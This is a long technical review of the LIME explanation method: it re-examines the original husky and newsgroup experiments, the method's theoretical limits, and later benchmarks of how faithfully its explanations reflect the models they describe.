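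González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, argue that people can do a task like this by relying on their existing beliefs when one model is sensible and the other is clearly odd. They tested this with models that answer questions about a passage. In one pair, they had trained the worse model to answer with the first occurrence of the question's last word. Participants picked the better model 95% of the time with the explanation method integrated gradients and 89% of the time with plain gradients, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the other pair, the worse model was a smaller model trained for the same task and about 20 points less accurate. Participants with plain gradients still picked the better model 85% of the time, but those with integrated gradients did so only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

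Neither method is LIME, so the numbers don't apply to LIME, but they show that a test with an easy pair of models can miss a large difference between explanation methods. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019) tested LIME and other methods on neural text classifiers. LIME was the best at justifying predictions with relevant words, but no method did impressively when people used the explanations to work out how a model behaved.

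In the other newsgroup experiment, crowd workers tried to repair the worse classifier. Ten people each saw ten explained messages, with ten words per explanation, and marked the words they thought the classifier should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues deleted those words and trained ten new classifiers, one per person. They then showed explanations of each new classifier to five more people, which produced 50 classifiers, and a third round produced 250.

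Accuracy on the web pages improved, and more so when submodular pick chose the messages. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so three rounds took about 11 minutes. With submodular pick, people removed an average of 200 words and largely agreed on which ones. At least half of the users chose each of 174 words, and all of them chose 68. Later users tended to compensate for poor choices by the first users.

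This is probably the strongest of the six experiments. The workers did not know that the web pages existed, and accuracy on those pages doesn't depend on what anyone says about trust. However, the experiment had no group that removed words after reading the messages without explanations, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from LIME. Wrong guesses also do little harm here, because deleting one harmless word from a vocabulary of thousands hardly affects a classifier, while rejecting a sound model can do much more harm.

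### Huskies and wolves

For the image experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues built a bad classifier on purpose. They hand-picked 20 training photos so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a logistic regression on features from an early layer of Inception, Google's image network. On 60 more photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" if there wasn't, whatever the animal looked like.

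The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photos with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were on a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photos with explanations and answered the same questions. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

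| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Ribeiro and colleagues add that the students were much more certain about the snow the second time. They acknowledge that the sample is small.

The first column shows that nearly half of the 27 students had thought of the snow without any help from LIME, and 17 already distrusted the classifier. The photos gave them a strong hint, since the only two in which the background didn't fit the animal were the two that the classifier got wrong.

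The experiment had no control group. The students looked at the same photos twice, and some might have thought of the snow on a second look anyway. Others may have mentioned it because the experimenters had just shown them pictures with the snow highlighted. A control group could have seen the photos twice without explanations, or with placebo explanations.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a version with both kinds of control in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They used a similar set of photos and the same type of network, and measured how well 242 crowd workers could predict the classifier's answers on new photos. After three rounds of training, people who saw no explanations were right 62.9% of the time, and people who saw a placebo 61.4%. People who saw explanations from Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal workings to highlight regions, were right 84.1% of the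 time. People who saw explanations from two other methods also did better than the group without explanations, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) still describes all three methods as particularly useful for detecting bias.

LIME was not among the six methods in that study, but Occlusion, one of the successful methods, is closely related to it. Occlusion covers parts of the image and records how the output changes. So the missing control group probably doesn't account for the 2016 result, at least for this task. When Colin and colleagues tested the six methods on images of two fox species from a standard collection, none helped.

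In a bachelor's thesis at Utrecht University, *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*, van Busschbach (2023) rebuilt the classifier and the explanations but did not repeat the study with people. Of the three explanations in the thesis, the two for predictions of "wolf" highlighted snow. The third, for a husky without snow, gave every patch a weight of zero. Greying out patches can remove snow but not add it, so the classifier answered "husky" for every altered copy. Changing the random seed, or using black patches instead of grey, changed which patches had the largest weights, although the snow remained recognisable.

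### Why the flaws were easy to find

LIME did not reveal the classifier's flaw in the photo of a husky without snow, even though the classifier was just as flawed on that photo as on the others. LIME can expose a flaw only under favourable conditions, and the husky and newsgroup experiments met nearly all of them.

- The husky flaw was deliberate. Ribeiro and colleagues knew what was wrong before they chose the photos and wrote the questions. They did not create the newsgroup flaw, but they had found it before the experiment and built a cleaned classifier to set against it.
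- Both flaws were strong. Snow separated the training photos perfectly, and the presence of "Posting" was almost as reliable a sign of atheism. A classifier with such a good cue has little reason to use anything else, so the cue dominates the explanation.
- People could see them. Once LIME highlights the snow, nobody needs special equipment or training to recognise it. A faint pattern that a particular scanner leaves in medical images would be another matter.
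- They had names. A student could write "snow", and an evaluator could mark the answer as correct. It is much harder to put a name to an odd interaction between income, age and length of credit history.
- Each flaw sat in parts that LIME can switch off, namely patches of an image or words in a text, unlike a colour cast over the whole photo.
- The examples contained the flaw. The students saw a snowy husky among just ten photos, whereas a rare flaw might not have turned up at all.

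Suppose a bank's model rejects too many people who have recently moved, because the bank's records system sometimes loses part of their payment history. Nobody planted this flaw, and it affects few applicants. For one of these applicants, LIME might correctly report that the model relied on a short payment history. That is an ordinary reason to refuse a loan, so a loan officer would have no cause to suspect a problem.

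### The case for demonstrations

Ribeiro and colleagues built the husky test to reproduce a situation in which a spurious cue is very difficult to spot from the raw data and the predictions, and to see whether people could detect it. They had good reason to use a classifier whose flaw they knew, because otherwise they could not have marked the students' answers.

The newsgroup example is realistic because nobody designed the flaw in the data to make LIME look good. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that many researchers had published classifiers for this task without realising that the classifiers would not generalise. They also cite an experiment by Groce and colleagues in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on 20 Newsgroups and still did not notice the serious problems in the data. With LIME's help, crowd workers with no training in machine learning could act on the flaw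 within minutes.

A demonstration can also settle whether detection is possible at all. One clear success is enough to show that a small linear model, fitted to the outputs of a classifier built on a neural network, can reveal something a person can use, which was reasonable to doubt beforehand. A failure would have been informative too, because a method that misses the snow when every wolf in the training images stands in it has little chance of finding anything subtler. But a success doesn't show how often the method will point to a problem that isn't there.

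In their 2016 article for a general audience, Ribeiro and colleagues went further and called explaining individual predictions "an effective way of assessing trust". But assessing trust means accepting good models as well as rejecting bad ones, and the husky experiment didn't include a good model.

### Hits and false alarms

After seeing the explanations, 24 of the 27 students (89%) did not trust the flawed husky classifier. A group that distrusted every classifier would have scored 100%. The experiment could not measure the false-alarm rate, the share of sound models that people reject after seeing explanations.

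To see why this matters, imagine reviewers who use explanations to check 1,000 models, 10% of which are flawed. They catch 90% of the flawed models, about the same as the students did, but they also reject 40% of the sound ones. (The 10% and the 40% are made up for illustration.)

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed models | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound models | 360 | 540 | 900 |
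| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

Only 90 of the 450 rejected models are flawed, or 20%. In general, if p is the share of models that are flawed, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of rejected models that are flawed = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

With the same hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 5%, two thirds of the rejected models would be flawed. With a false-alarm rate of 90%, only 10% would be flawed, the same share as if the reviewers rejected models at random. The husky result is compatible with all three cases.

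Even at 40%, the review has some value. Only 10 of the 550 accepted models are flawed, less than 2%, so an accepted model is very likely sound. But someone would have to re-examine the other 450 models to find the 90 flawed ones, and the owners of the 360 sound models would have to wait or do without them.

The false-alarm rate could well be high, because sound models can have explanations that look wrong, like the model that used age to interpret blood pressure. The students were also suspicious from the start, although a classifier that gets eight photos out of ten right gives people little reason to trust it anyway.

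The other experiments from 2016 don't measure how often people raise false alarms. The simulated trust test penalised false alarms, but its simulated users always knew which words were untrustworthy, so they never mistook a good reason for a bad one. In the newsgroup test, the workers only had to say which of two classifiers was better, which a person can do reliably while distrusting both. Measuring the false-alarm rate would take a blinded test in which some of the models are sound.

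## Why complex inputs are harder for a local linear model

The husky and newsgroup classifiers each relied on a single feature that LIME could remove, such as a patch of snow or the word "Posting". A loan file, an X-ray or a long contract may contain no such feature. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveys the method's known problems, including unstable explanations, sensitivity to settings and poor local fidelity where the classifier is far from linear. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) shows that people can also make explanations misleading deliberately.

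### What LIME's weights converge to

LIME's weights vary from run to run, but they converge to fixed values when it samples enough perturbed copies of the input. Damien Garreau and co-authors derived these values for images, text and tabular data.

The result is simplest for images. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What does LIME really see in images?*, assume that the classifier's output is bounded, as a probability is, that the explanation keeps every superpixel, and that there are enough copies for the ridge penalty not to matter. The software switches each superpixel on or off with equal probability, independently of the others. With a very wide kernel, the weight of superpixel j then converges to

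wⱼ = 2 · ( E[f(x) | superpixel j is on] − E[f(x)] )

where f(x) is the classifier's output on a random copy x, and E is the average over copies. Half the copies have superpixel j on, so this is the same as the average output with j on minus the average output with j off.

For a long text, the limit is roughly proportional to the classifier's average output when a word is present minus its average output when other words are present. This gives sensible answers for simple classifiers. Many older text classifiers score each word by how often it occurs in the text, with extra weight for words that are rare elsewhere, then multiply each score by a fixed coefficient and add up the results. For these classifiers, Mardaoui and Garreau found that LIME gives each word a weight of about 1.36 times the product of its coefficient and its score.

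The first result for tables needed stricter assumptions. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) assumes a linear classifier and independent, normally distributed columns with equal variance. It also measures distance on the original values, whereas the software compares bins. Under these assumptions, a column's weight is its coefficient times the amount by which its average inside the applicant's bin exceeds its average outside. Both averages count nearby copies more heavily.

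If the gap is zero, an important column gets no weight. One classifier that Garreau and von Luxburg tested computed 10x₁ − 10x₂ and ignored eight other columns. At a kernel width of 1, the weights for x₁ and x₂ were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two coefficients are the same size. At a width of 0.53, the second column's weight vanished but the first column's did not. They later found that weights can also cancel in the default software.

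Suppose a bank's score rises steadily with income, and the average incomes in the four bins are 20,000, 40,000, 60,000 and 120,000. For an applicant in the third bin, the other three bins also average 60,000, so income gets a weight of zero, however heavily the model relies on it. An auditor who wanted to know whether the model uses income at all would wrongly conclude that it doesn't. One could still defend the zero weight, since this income neither helps nor hurts the applicant compared with the alternatives.

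### Cues that no part contains

In the sepia photographs that Ribeiro and colleagues mentioned, the cue isn't in any one part. Suppose a classifier measures a photograph's average tint and labels it "retro" if it is brown enough. Unless the user picks a colour, the software replaces each superpixel it hides with that superpixel's average colour. This leaves the photograph's average tint unchanged, so every altered copy gets the same output and every weight is zero.

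If the user picks grey instead, greying out a patch removes its share of the brown, so the weight spreads over the whole picture. Garreau and Mardaoui's photographs had about 60 superpixels on average, so each would get roughly a sixtieth of the total. The software would still highlight the top five, which would be the largest or brownest patches, and a user might well look for a meaning in the objects they happen to show. A blur over the whole image also isn't confined to any one patch.

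The choice of replacement colour can also hide a cue that is in one place. For a classifier that is linear in the pixel values, Garreau and Mardaoui proved that a superpixel's weight is the sum, over its pixels, of each pixel's coefficient times the difference between the pixel's value and its replacement. They tested this on a handwritten digit, using a classifier with its largest coefficients in the lower right corner. Because the corner and the replacement were both black, LIME gave the corner a weight of zero, even though brightening it would have changed the output a lot. The default replacement colour could cause the same problem with the husky classifier, because a smooth patch of snow still looks like snow after the software replaces each pixel with the patch's average colour.

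With text, LIME can only delete words that are already there, so if a classifier rejects an application because the letter never mentions a job, the explanation can't show that reason. A list of word weights also can't express word order.

### Where the patch boundaries fall

The image software groups pixels by colour and position, without using the classifier, so a boundary between groups may split a feature the classifier relies on.

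Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a classifier that returns 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright enough and 0 otherwise. If one superpixel contains the whole shape, that superpixel gets a weight of 1. If the shape is spread over p superpixels, the classifier returns 1 only when all p are on. This happens in 1/2ᵖ of all the copies, and in 1/2ᵖ⁻¹ of the copies where a given one of the p is on. The formula above therefore gives each a weight of 2 · (1/2ᵖ⁻¹ − 1/2ᵖ) = 1/2ᵖ⁻¹. If the shape is spread over two superpixels, each gets 0.5, even if one of them contains only a sliver of the shape. Five runs of 1,000 copies on images of handwritten digits agreed with the theory.

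The weights fall more slowly for text, because the text software makes copies with nearly every word present as often as any other kind. With a very wide kernel, the formulas give these weights:

| Parts the classifier needs all at once | Weight of each part in an image | Weight of each part in a long text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.05 |

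How important an object looks therefore depends on how many superpixels the software cuts it into. Suppose a classifier's output is the average of two detectors, one for snow and one for the shape of a wolf. LIME's explanation of the classifier is then the average of its explanations of the two detectors. If the smooth snow forms one superpixel and the wolf covers five, the snow gets a weight of 0.5 and each wolf superpixel gets about 0.03. The classifier would appear to use only snow, although the two detectors count equally. This is one way an explanation could raise a false alarm about a reasonable classifier.

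Real networks are rarely this strict, and the formulas describe them less well. Garreau and Mardaoui used the linear formula to predict which five superpixels LIME would rank highest. They measured overlap as the number of superpixels in both lists divided by the number in either. For small images, the overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with twelve layers. For larger photographs, it was 0.43 with MobileNetV2, a compact network from 2018. Random lists would score about 0.05, so the theory for simple classifiers still has some predictive value for complicated ones, but much less.

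### Altered copies that look like nothing real

A classifier learns from ordinary photographs or sentences, but LIME queries it on photographs with half the patches painted over or sentences with half the words missing. Training does not ensure that the classifier's outputs on these altered inputs are sensible, so the surrogate may describe behaviour that never occurs in use.

Deleting random words can make a sentence ungrammatical. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad" becoming "movie bad". This problem is worst for a classifier that judges grammar, because deleting random words from an ungrammatical sentence usually leaves another ungrammatical sentence. The classifier's output hardly changes, so the surrogate learns little about where the error was.

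A method published in January 2026 masks selected words and has a large language model fill the gaps, producing one fluent sentence per mask and leaving all other words unchanged. Half of the new sentences are supposed to keep the classifier's label and half are supposed to change it. The method then fits a linear surrogate to the classifier's outputs, as LIME does, but it needs only 20 altered copies of the input. LLiMe, an earlier method, lets a language model paraphrase freely, which changes many words at once and makes it hard to tell which one mattered.

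Mihaila and colleagues compared the methods on 150 short texts, using classifiers built on BERT, a language model from 2018. People had marked the words that justified each label. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a marked word above an unmarked one, so random weights would score about 0.5.

| Method | Film reviews | Hate speech | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
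| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM scored highest on all three tasks, even though integrated gradients uses the classifier's internal workings. On a second measure, which penalises highlighting too many words, integrated gradients did better on two of the three.

Mihaila and colleagues describe these results as improved fidelity, but they measure agreement with people's choices, which is plausibility. If a classifier relied on "Posting", a faithful explanation would score poorly. They also tested only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. The method is partly built to agree with people, since it more often masks words that seem important in advance, such as strong sentiment words. That may help with ordinary reviews, but it is worrying in a tool for finding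 cues nobody expected.

LIME scored 0.255 on grammar, well below the 0.5 or so expected if broken text merely added noise, so something must have pushed the marked words down the ranking. The kernel width may be part of the reason. Mihaila and colleagues give LIME's default as 0.75, but that number comes from the formula for tabular data, and the default for text is 25 in the code's units. If they ran it at 0.75, a copy of the text missing one word out of twenty would have had a weight of about 0.003, leaving LIME almost nothing to learn from.

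LIME-LLM's score also depends on which language model writes the copies. On film reviews, it scored 0.681 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.578 with GPT-4.1. The method avoids the arbitrariness of deletion but depends on another black box. It is a promising fix for short texts, but it was tested only on a small benchmark, and nobody has shown that it makes explanations more faithful.

### Features that depend on each other

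LIME varies a table's columns independently, so it may run a loan model on a made-up 22-year-old with thirty years of credit history. No such person appears in the model's training data, but the prediction still helps determine the weights in a real applicant's explanation.

Correlated columns make matters worse, but a linear surrogate can go wrong without them. In *Regional Explanations*, published in April 2026, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) made every column independent so that correlation couldn't be to blame. Their simplest model was

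f(X) = X₁ + X₂ if X₆ ≤ 0, and X₃ + X₄ if X₆ > 0

with six columns that each vary evenly between −1 and 1. For any one input, the model adds up only two of the first four columns. Amoukou and Brunel left out X₆, took the two columns with the largest weights, and checked whether they were the two in the sum.

LIME's picks were right 53% of the time. Someone who knew which four columns the model ever uses and guessed two of them at random would be right 50% of the time. On two more complicated models of the same kind, LIME's picks were right 43% and 44% of the time, while the same guessing would still get 50%. Shapley values did no better, with 41%, 30% and 44% on the three models.

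LIME varies X₆ along with everything else, so about half the copies land on the other side of the switch, where the other two columns decide the output. LIME then gives all four columns some weight and ranks them more by how extreme each value is than by which side of the switch the input lies on. A bank might well have a model like this, with one set of rules for people with a short credit history and another for everyone else. An applicant with a long history could then receive reasons based on the rules for short ones.

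Amoukou and Brunel hold that a local explanation should give no importance to a column that plays no part in the prediction. The weight LIME gives X₃ has some meaning, because X₃ would have mattered if X₆ had been different. But somebody who asks why the bank refused them wants to know about the rules the bank applied to them.

Their own method, R-LOCO, measures how much worse the model predicts each case without a given column. It then groups cases with similar patterns and gives every member of a group the group's average. On the three artificial models it found 97%, 86% and 67% of the right columns. Amoukou and Brunel also tried it on two real tables, about diabetes and California housing. The right explanations were unknown there, so they masked the top-ranked columns and measured how much the predictions suffered. R-LOCO did best on the diabetes data and for the three most important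 columns of the housing data, but a rival method was slightly ahead on housing after that. They did not test it on text or images. Because everyone in a group gets the same explanation, a bank couldn't use R-LOCO to tell one applicant why their case differed from another's in the same group.

Another option is to build the surrogate from straight pieces that join end to end. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) introduces HF-LIME, which fits this kind of surrogate to copies drawn from a ball around the input. The surrogate can then give a column one slope below a threshold and another above it.

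Shrestha and colleagues tested HF-LIME on five tables with 9 to 32 columns, using three kinds of classifier. The typical gap between the surrogate's output and the classifier's was 64.8% smaller than with LIME. LEMON, an earlier method that draws copies from the same kind of ball but fits an ordinary linear model, reduced the gap by 47%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from staying close to the input rather than from letting the surrogate bend. In one case, a neural network for breast cancer data at LIME's default width, LIME's typical error was 0.985 on a scale from 0 to 1, worse than if its surrogate had always output 0.5. LEMON's error was 0.228 and HF-LIME's was 0.287.

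The comparison favours the newer methods, because Shrestha and colleagues drew the test points from the same ball that HF-LIME and LEMON learn from, while LIME learns from a much wider area. The comparison is still a fair criticism of LIME, which is meant to give a local explanation. The test measures only local fidelity, not faithfulness. The ball extends equally in every direction, so HF-LIME still queries combinations of values that no real person has. Shrestha and colleagues leave images and time series to future work.

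### Too many parts and too few copies

Even when the limit is a good explanation, the user gets only an estimate of it. Suppose an image has 60 superpixels and the classifier needs eight particular ones at once. In a default run of 1,000 copies, about four copies will have all eight on. Any other superpixel has a one in 16 chance of being on in all four. About three irrelevant superpixels will therefore get roughly the same weight as the eight essential ones, and these three will change from run to run.

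LIME's weights vary little between runs on small inputs. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 20 times on a linear model that predicts house prices from 13 features, using 1,000 perturbed copies per run, and the weights stayed close to their theoretical values. Mardaoui and Garreau got a similar result from 100 runs at the default settings on a review with 35 distinct words. But in van Busschbach's reconstruction of the husky classifier, changing only the random seed changed which image patches ranked highest.

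In the theorems, the number of copies sufficient to guarantee a given precision grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and the ninth power of the number of distinct words. Doubling these counts multiplies the sufficient number of copies by 128 and 512, respectively. The number actually needed is probably far lower, as the runs on short reviews suggest. But for a large input, a user has no practical guarantee that the default number of copies is enough.

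Several variants of LIME, including *GLIME* (2023), change the sampling or the weighting to make repeated runs agree. Mihaila and colleagues point out that most of these variants still delete words and so still produce broken text. A user can also run LIME several times and compare the lists. If the lists differ, the user knows not to rely on any one of them, but even matching lists may be wrong, since LIME would give the sepia classifier the same row of zeros every time.

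### Long documents and language models

Many text classifiers are now large language models that receive a whole document with instructions for labelling it. LIME can still treat such a model as a black box, but the user has to make some choices that were unnecessary for short film reviews.

One difficulty is deciding what to count as a part. A file of 10,000 words may have 2,000 distinct ones, and a loan officer would learn very little from a list of ten words with tiny weights. Sentences or paragraphs are more natural parts, but the explanation then can't show what within them mattered. Long documents also repeat information. If an application mentions a bankruptcy in three places, deleting one mention changes nothing, as with OR in the earlier example, so each mention may look unimportant. The instructions can't be counted as parts, because without them the language model no longer has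 a classification task.

LIME also needs a number from the classifier, and a language model may return only a label. The user can ask the model for a probability or repeat each query and count how often each label appears, but repetition multiplies the computation required.

LIME already requires a lot of computation. At the default settings, it makes 5,000 copies with about half the text left in each, so one explanation means processing about 2,500 times as much text as the original prediction. For a 10,000-word file, that is 25 million words. A bank might accept this for a single disputed decision, but would be unlikely to do so for every refusal.

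LIME-LLM needs only 20 queries to the classifier, which would save a lot of compute if the classifier is demanding to run. But a language model has to write the copies, which takes time. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 150 short texts took 58 minutes, or about 23 seconds each, with a single call per text. LLiMe needed 3,550 calls and 11 hours. It also failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the hate speech examples, probably because the language model's safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

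Mihaila and colleagues did not test long documents, and the method would have to change to handle them. Each copy repeats all the text outside the gaps, so 20 copies of a 10,000-word file would mean generating 200,000 words. Twenty copies are far too few to estimate separate weights for 500 sentences. They might be enough for a file split into a dozen sections, but then the loan officer would learn only which section to read.

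## Measuring whether an explanation matches the model

When LIME lists high debt as the reason for a refusal, the list doesn't show whether the model relied on debt. Researchers can check this computationally in two ways. They can explain a model whose deciding features they already know and see whether the explanation identifies them. Or they can change the input of any model and see whether the output responds as the explanation implies.

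### Models that people can read

In the 2016 recall test, the words that two simple classifiers used were known, and LIME found over 90% of them. Later researchers ran similar tests on tabular data, mostly with logistic regression, which multiplies each column's value by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability p. The total is the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and each column's term in it can serve as that column's true contribution.

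*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021) compared explanations with these terms on 20 tables. It also used naive Bayes, another simple classifier whose log odds are a sum with one term per column. The score was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the explanation ranks the columns in their true order of importance, about 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if it reverses the true order.

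| Average rank correlation with the true terms | Logistic regression | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.497 | 0.552 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.396 | 0.401 |
| Local permutation importance | 0.550 | 0.629 |

Local permutation importance, a much simpler method, replaces one value at a time with values from other rows and averages the change in output. LIME's results varied widely between tables, from 0.048 to 0.811 for logistic regression. For naive Bayes on a table of spam emails, the correlation was −0.259.

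These scores are much worse than the 2016 figure, but the test itself may be part of the reason. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues standardised the numerical columns, so each had an average of zero. For a model that is a sum of terms, a column's Shapley value is its term minus that term's average, which is zero here. KernelSHAP should therefore have scored close to 1 on any table with only numerical columns, such as the spam table, but it scored 0.244 there for logistic regression. Something in the set-up probably lowered KernelSHAP's scores, and it may have lowered LIME's too.

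Column scaling also mattered. When Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues rescaled every column to run from 0 to 1, LIME's average for logistic regression fell to 0.15, although the models predicted about as well as before. They suspect that explanation methods make hidden assumptions about how the data are distributed. A simpler possibility is that rescaling changed the true terms LIME is scored against. Each column's term now measures the distance from the column's minimum, while LIME still compares the applicant's bin with the other bins. An applicant with an average income then has a large true term for income and a LIME weight near zero.

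The results are very different with a different answer key. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark with six explanation methods, seven real tables and a generator of synthetic data. For logistic regression, its key evidently ranks the columns by coefficient, because methods that measure the slope of the model's output match it perfectly. One score is the share of the model's most important columns that also appear at the top of the explanation. The tables include HELOC, which contains home-equity credit applications, and Adult, which contains American census data.

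| Share of the top columns found | HELOC | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.924 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.363 |
| Random weights | 0.149 | 0.188 |

This is the closest later test to the one from 2016, and LIME again finds over 90%. SHAP does little better than random weights on HELOC, but that doesn't make it wrong, because a coefficient describes how steeply the output changes with a column, whereas SHAP measures how far an applicant's value moved the output away from the average. A column with a large coefficient therefore has a SHAP value of zero for an applicant whose value is average.

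Both studies used logistic regression on the Adult data, but LIME's rank correlation with the key was 0.27 in one and 0.876 in the other. The studies prepared the data differently and used different keys. They probably also ran different versions of LIME, since a version that matches coefficients as closely as 0.876 is likely to fit slopes instead of comparing bins.

The 2016 test used text, but there is little later evidence on text. *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (2021) compares explanations with the true contributions in a logistic regression for medical text. In the example it shows, LIME's list shares only two words with the true list, "intubated" and "unrespons", while SHAP's list is almost identical to the true one. One example can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that LIME can do poorly even on a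 simple text classifier.

So the 2016 figure holds only under narrow conditions. LIME can find most of the top features of a logistic regression when the coefficients serve as the answer key, but it does worse when the test grades the order of the features or defines contribution differently. This evidence also doesn't support extending the figure to neural networks, because Agarwal and colleagues had no answer key for theirs. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues regard tests on simple models as a sanity check, which a method can pass and still fail on complicated models.

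### Synthetic data

Researchers can also generate data from a rule they choose, train a model on it and score explanations against the rule. But the rule describes the data, and the model may have learned something else. Suppose loan default depends only on debt and income, but spending closely tracks debt and postcode closely tracks income. A model could then predict default accurately from spending and postcode, and an explanation that correctly listed those two columns would score zero.

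Agarwal and colleagues credit Faber and colleagues with demonstrating this problem, and they designed their generator to avoid it. It produces well-separated clusters of cases, makes the columns independent within each cluster, and picks at random which columns decide the label there. They prove that any accurate model trained on such data must follow the rule that sets the labels. However, the data are less realistic, because the columns in a real loan file are correlated, and correlation is a known difficulty for LIME.

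Another option is to write the model by hand instead of training it, as Amoukou and Brunel did with their model that switches between two pairs of columns. The correct explanation is then known exactly, but nobody would deploy the model.

### A neural network with a known cause

*On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification* (Praher, Prinz and colleagues, 2021) tested LIME on a neural network that decides whether a short piece of music contains singing. The network's input is a spectrogram, a picture of which frequencies sound at each moment, and LIME used 20 rectangles of the spectrogram as its parts. Each explanation used 8,192 altered copies, enough to make the results stable.

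They first drew shapes, as conspicuous as the snow behind the wolves, on spectrograms of instrumental music until the network classified the music as singing. In the examples they show, LIME highlighted these shapes, and its surrogate models fit well.

They then used adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes too small for a person to notice but chosen to flip the classifier's answer. In some excerpts, changing a single rectangle was enough, so the right explanation was that rectangle. LIME ranked it first in fewer than half of those excerpts. This was better than the 5% expected from picking a rectangle at random, but a user relying on LIME's top choice would have looked in the wrong place more often than not.

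In a related test, Praher and colleagues started with changes that covered the whole spectrogram and kept only those inside LIME's top three rectangles. This reproduced the wrong answer in 21% to 53% of cases, depending on the type of attack and the direction of the flip. Choosing the rectangles with the largest changes nearly always worked better.

The test is somewhat harsh on LIME, because the change in one rectangle explains why the answer flipped, while LIME estimates how much each rectangle contributes to the output compared with a blank one. If the network was close to classifying the excerpt as "singing" before the change, other rectangles may well contribute more than the altered one. Still, a user who wants to know why the network detects a voice in an instrumental passage needs to find the altered rectangle.

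### Local fidelity

Most of the time nobody knows the right answer, and the easiest score to get is local fidelity, which the LIME software reports with each explanation. The inputs are the altered copies and the outputs of both models on them. The score is the share of variance that the surrogate explains:

R² = 1 − Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² / Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − f̄)²

where f̄ is the weighted average of the classifier's outputs. A perfect fit gives 1.

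A low R² is a useful sign that a linear model can't describe the classifier near this input, but a high R² is less informative. Praher and colleagues compared R² for explanations that found the single altered rectangle and explanations that missed it. The average was only slightly higher for the correct ones, and the ranges overlapped so much that a user could not have told a right explanation from a wrong one by its score.

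### Deletion tests

A deletion test removes the parts that an explanation lists and measures how the output changes. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, use two scores of this kind, which come from a benchmark called ERASER:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the listed parts)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the listed parts alone)

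A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning the model's score falls sharply when the listed parts are removed, and a sufficiency score near zero, meaning the model's score changes little when only those parts are kept. Suppose a model gives an applicant a refusal score of 0.90, and the explanation lists missed payments and debt. If the refusal score drops to 0.30 when those two are removed, comprehensiveness is 0.60. If it is 0.85 when only those two are kept, sufficiency is 0.05.

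Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores can contradict each other. Suppose the model refuses anyone with missed payments or high debt, the applicant has both, and the explanation lists only the missed payments. The explanation has perfect sufficiency because the missed payments alone lead to refusal, but zero comprehensiveness because the debt still leads to refusal when the missed payments are removed. If the model instead refuses only people with both problems, the same explanation has perfect comprehensiveness and the worst possible sufficiency.

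Columns in a table have no natural "off" setting, so Agarwal and colleagues alter the values of the top columns and measure the change in predicted probability. Averaged over all their datasets and both kinds of model, LIME was among the three best methods on this score. But the score measures something other than a match with the answer key. For the logistic regression on the Adult data, integrated gradients matched the key exactly and LIME made some errors, yet altering LIME's columns changed the output slightly more, by an average of 0.126 compared with 0.124.

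The score also depends on how the model reacts to inputs with words masked. El Kacemi and colleagues trained a language model to classify cases from the European Court of Human Rights, with and without a penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. The penalty worsened the sufficiency of SHAP's explanations in all five training runs, while the model's accuracy did not change. A version of the penalty built from randomly shuffled word pairs had the same effect. Sufficiency can't distinguish whether SHAP matched the new models less well, or matched them as well as before but the models reacted differently to a text with most of its words masked.

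Very confident models cause another difficulty. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, predicted levels of malnutrition in Madagascar from 83 columns and only 253 records. They replaced the top k columns with their averages and computed, apart from a tiny constant,

F = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top k)| / f(x)

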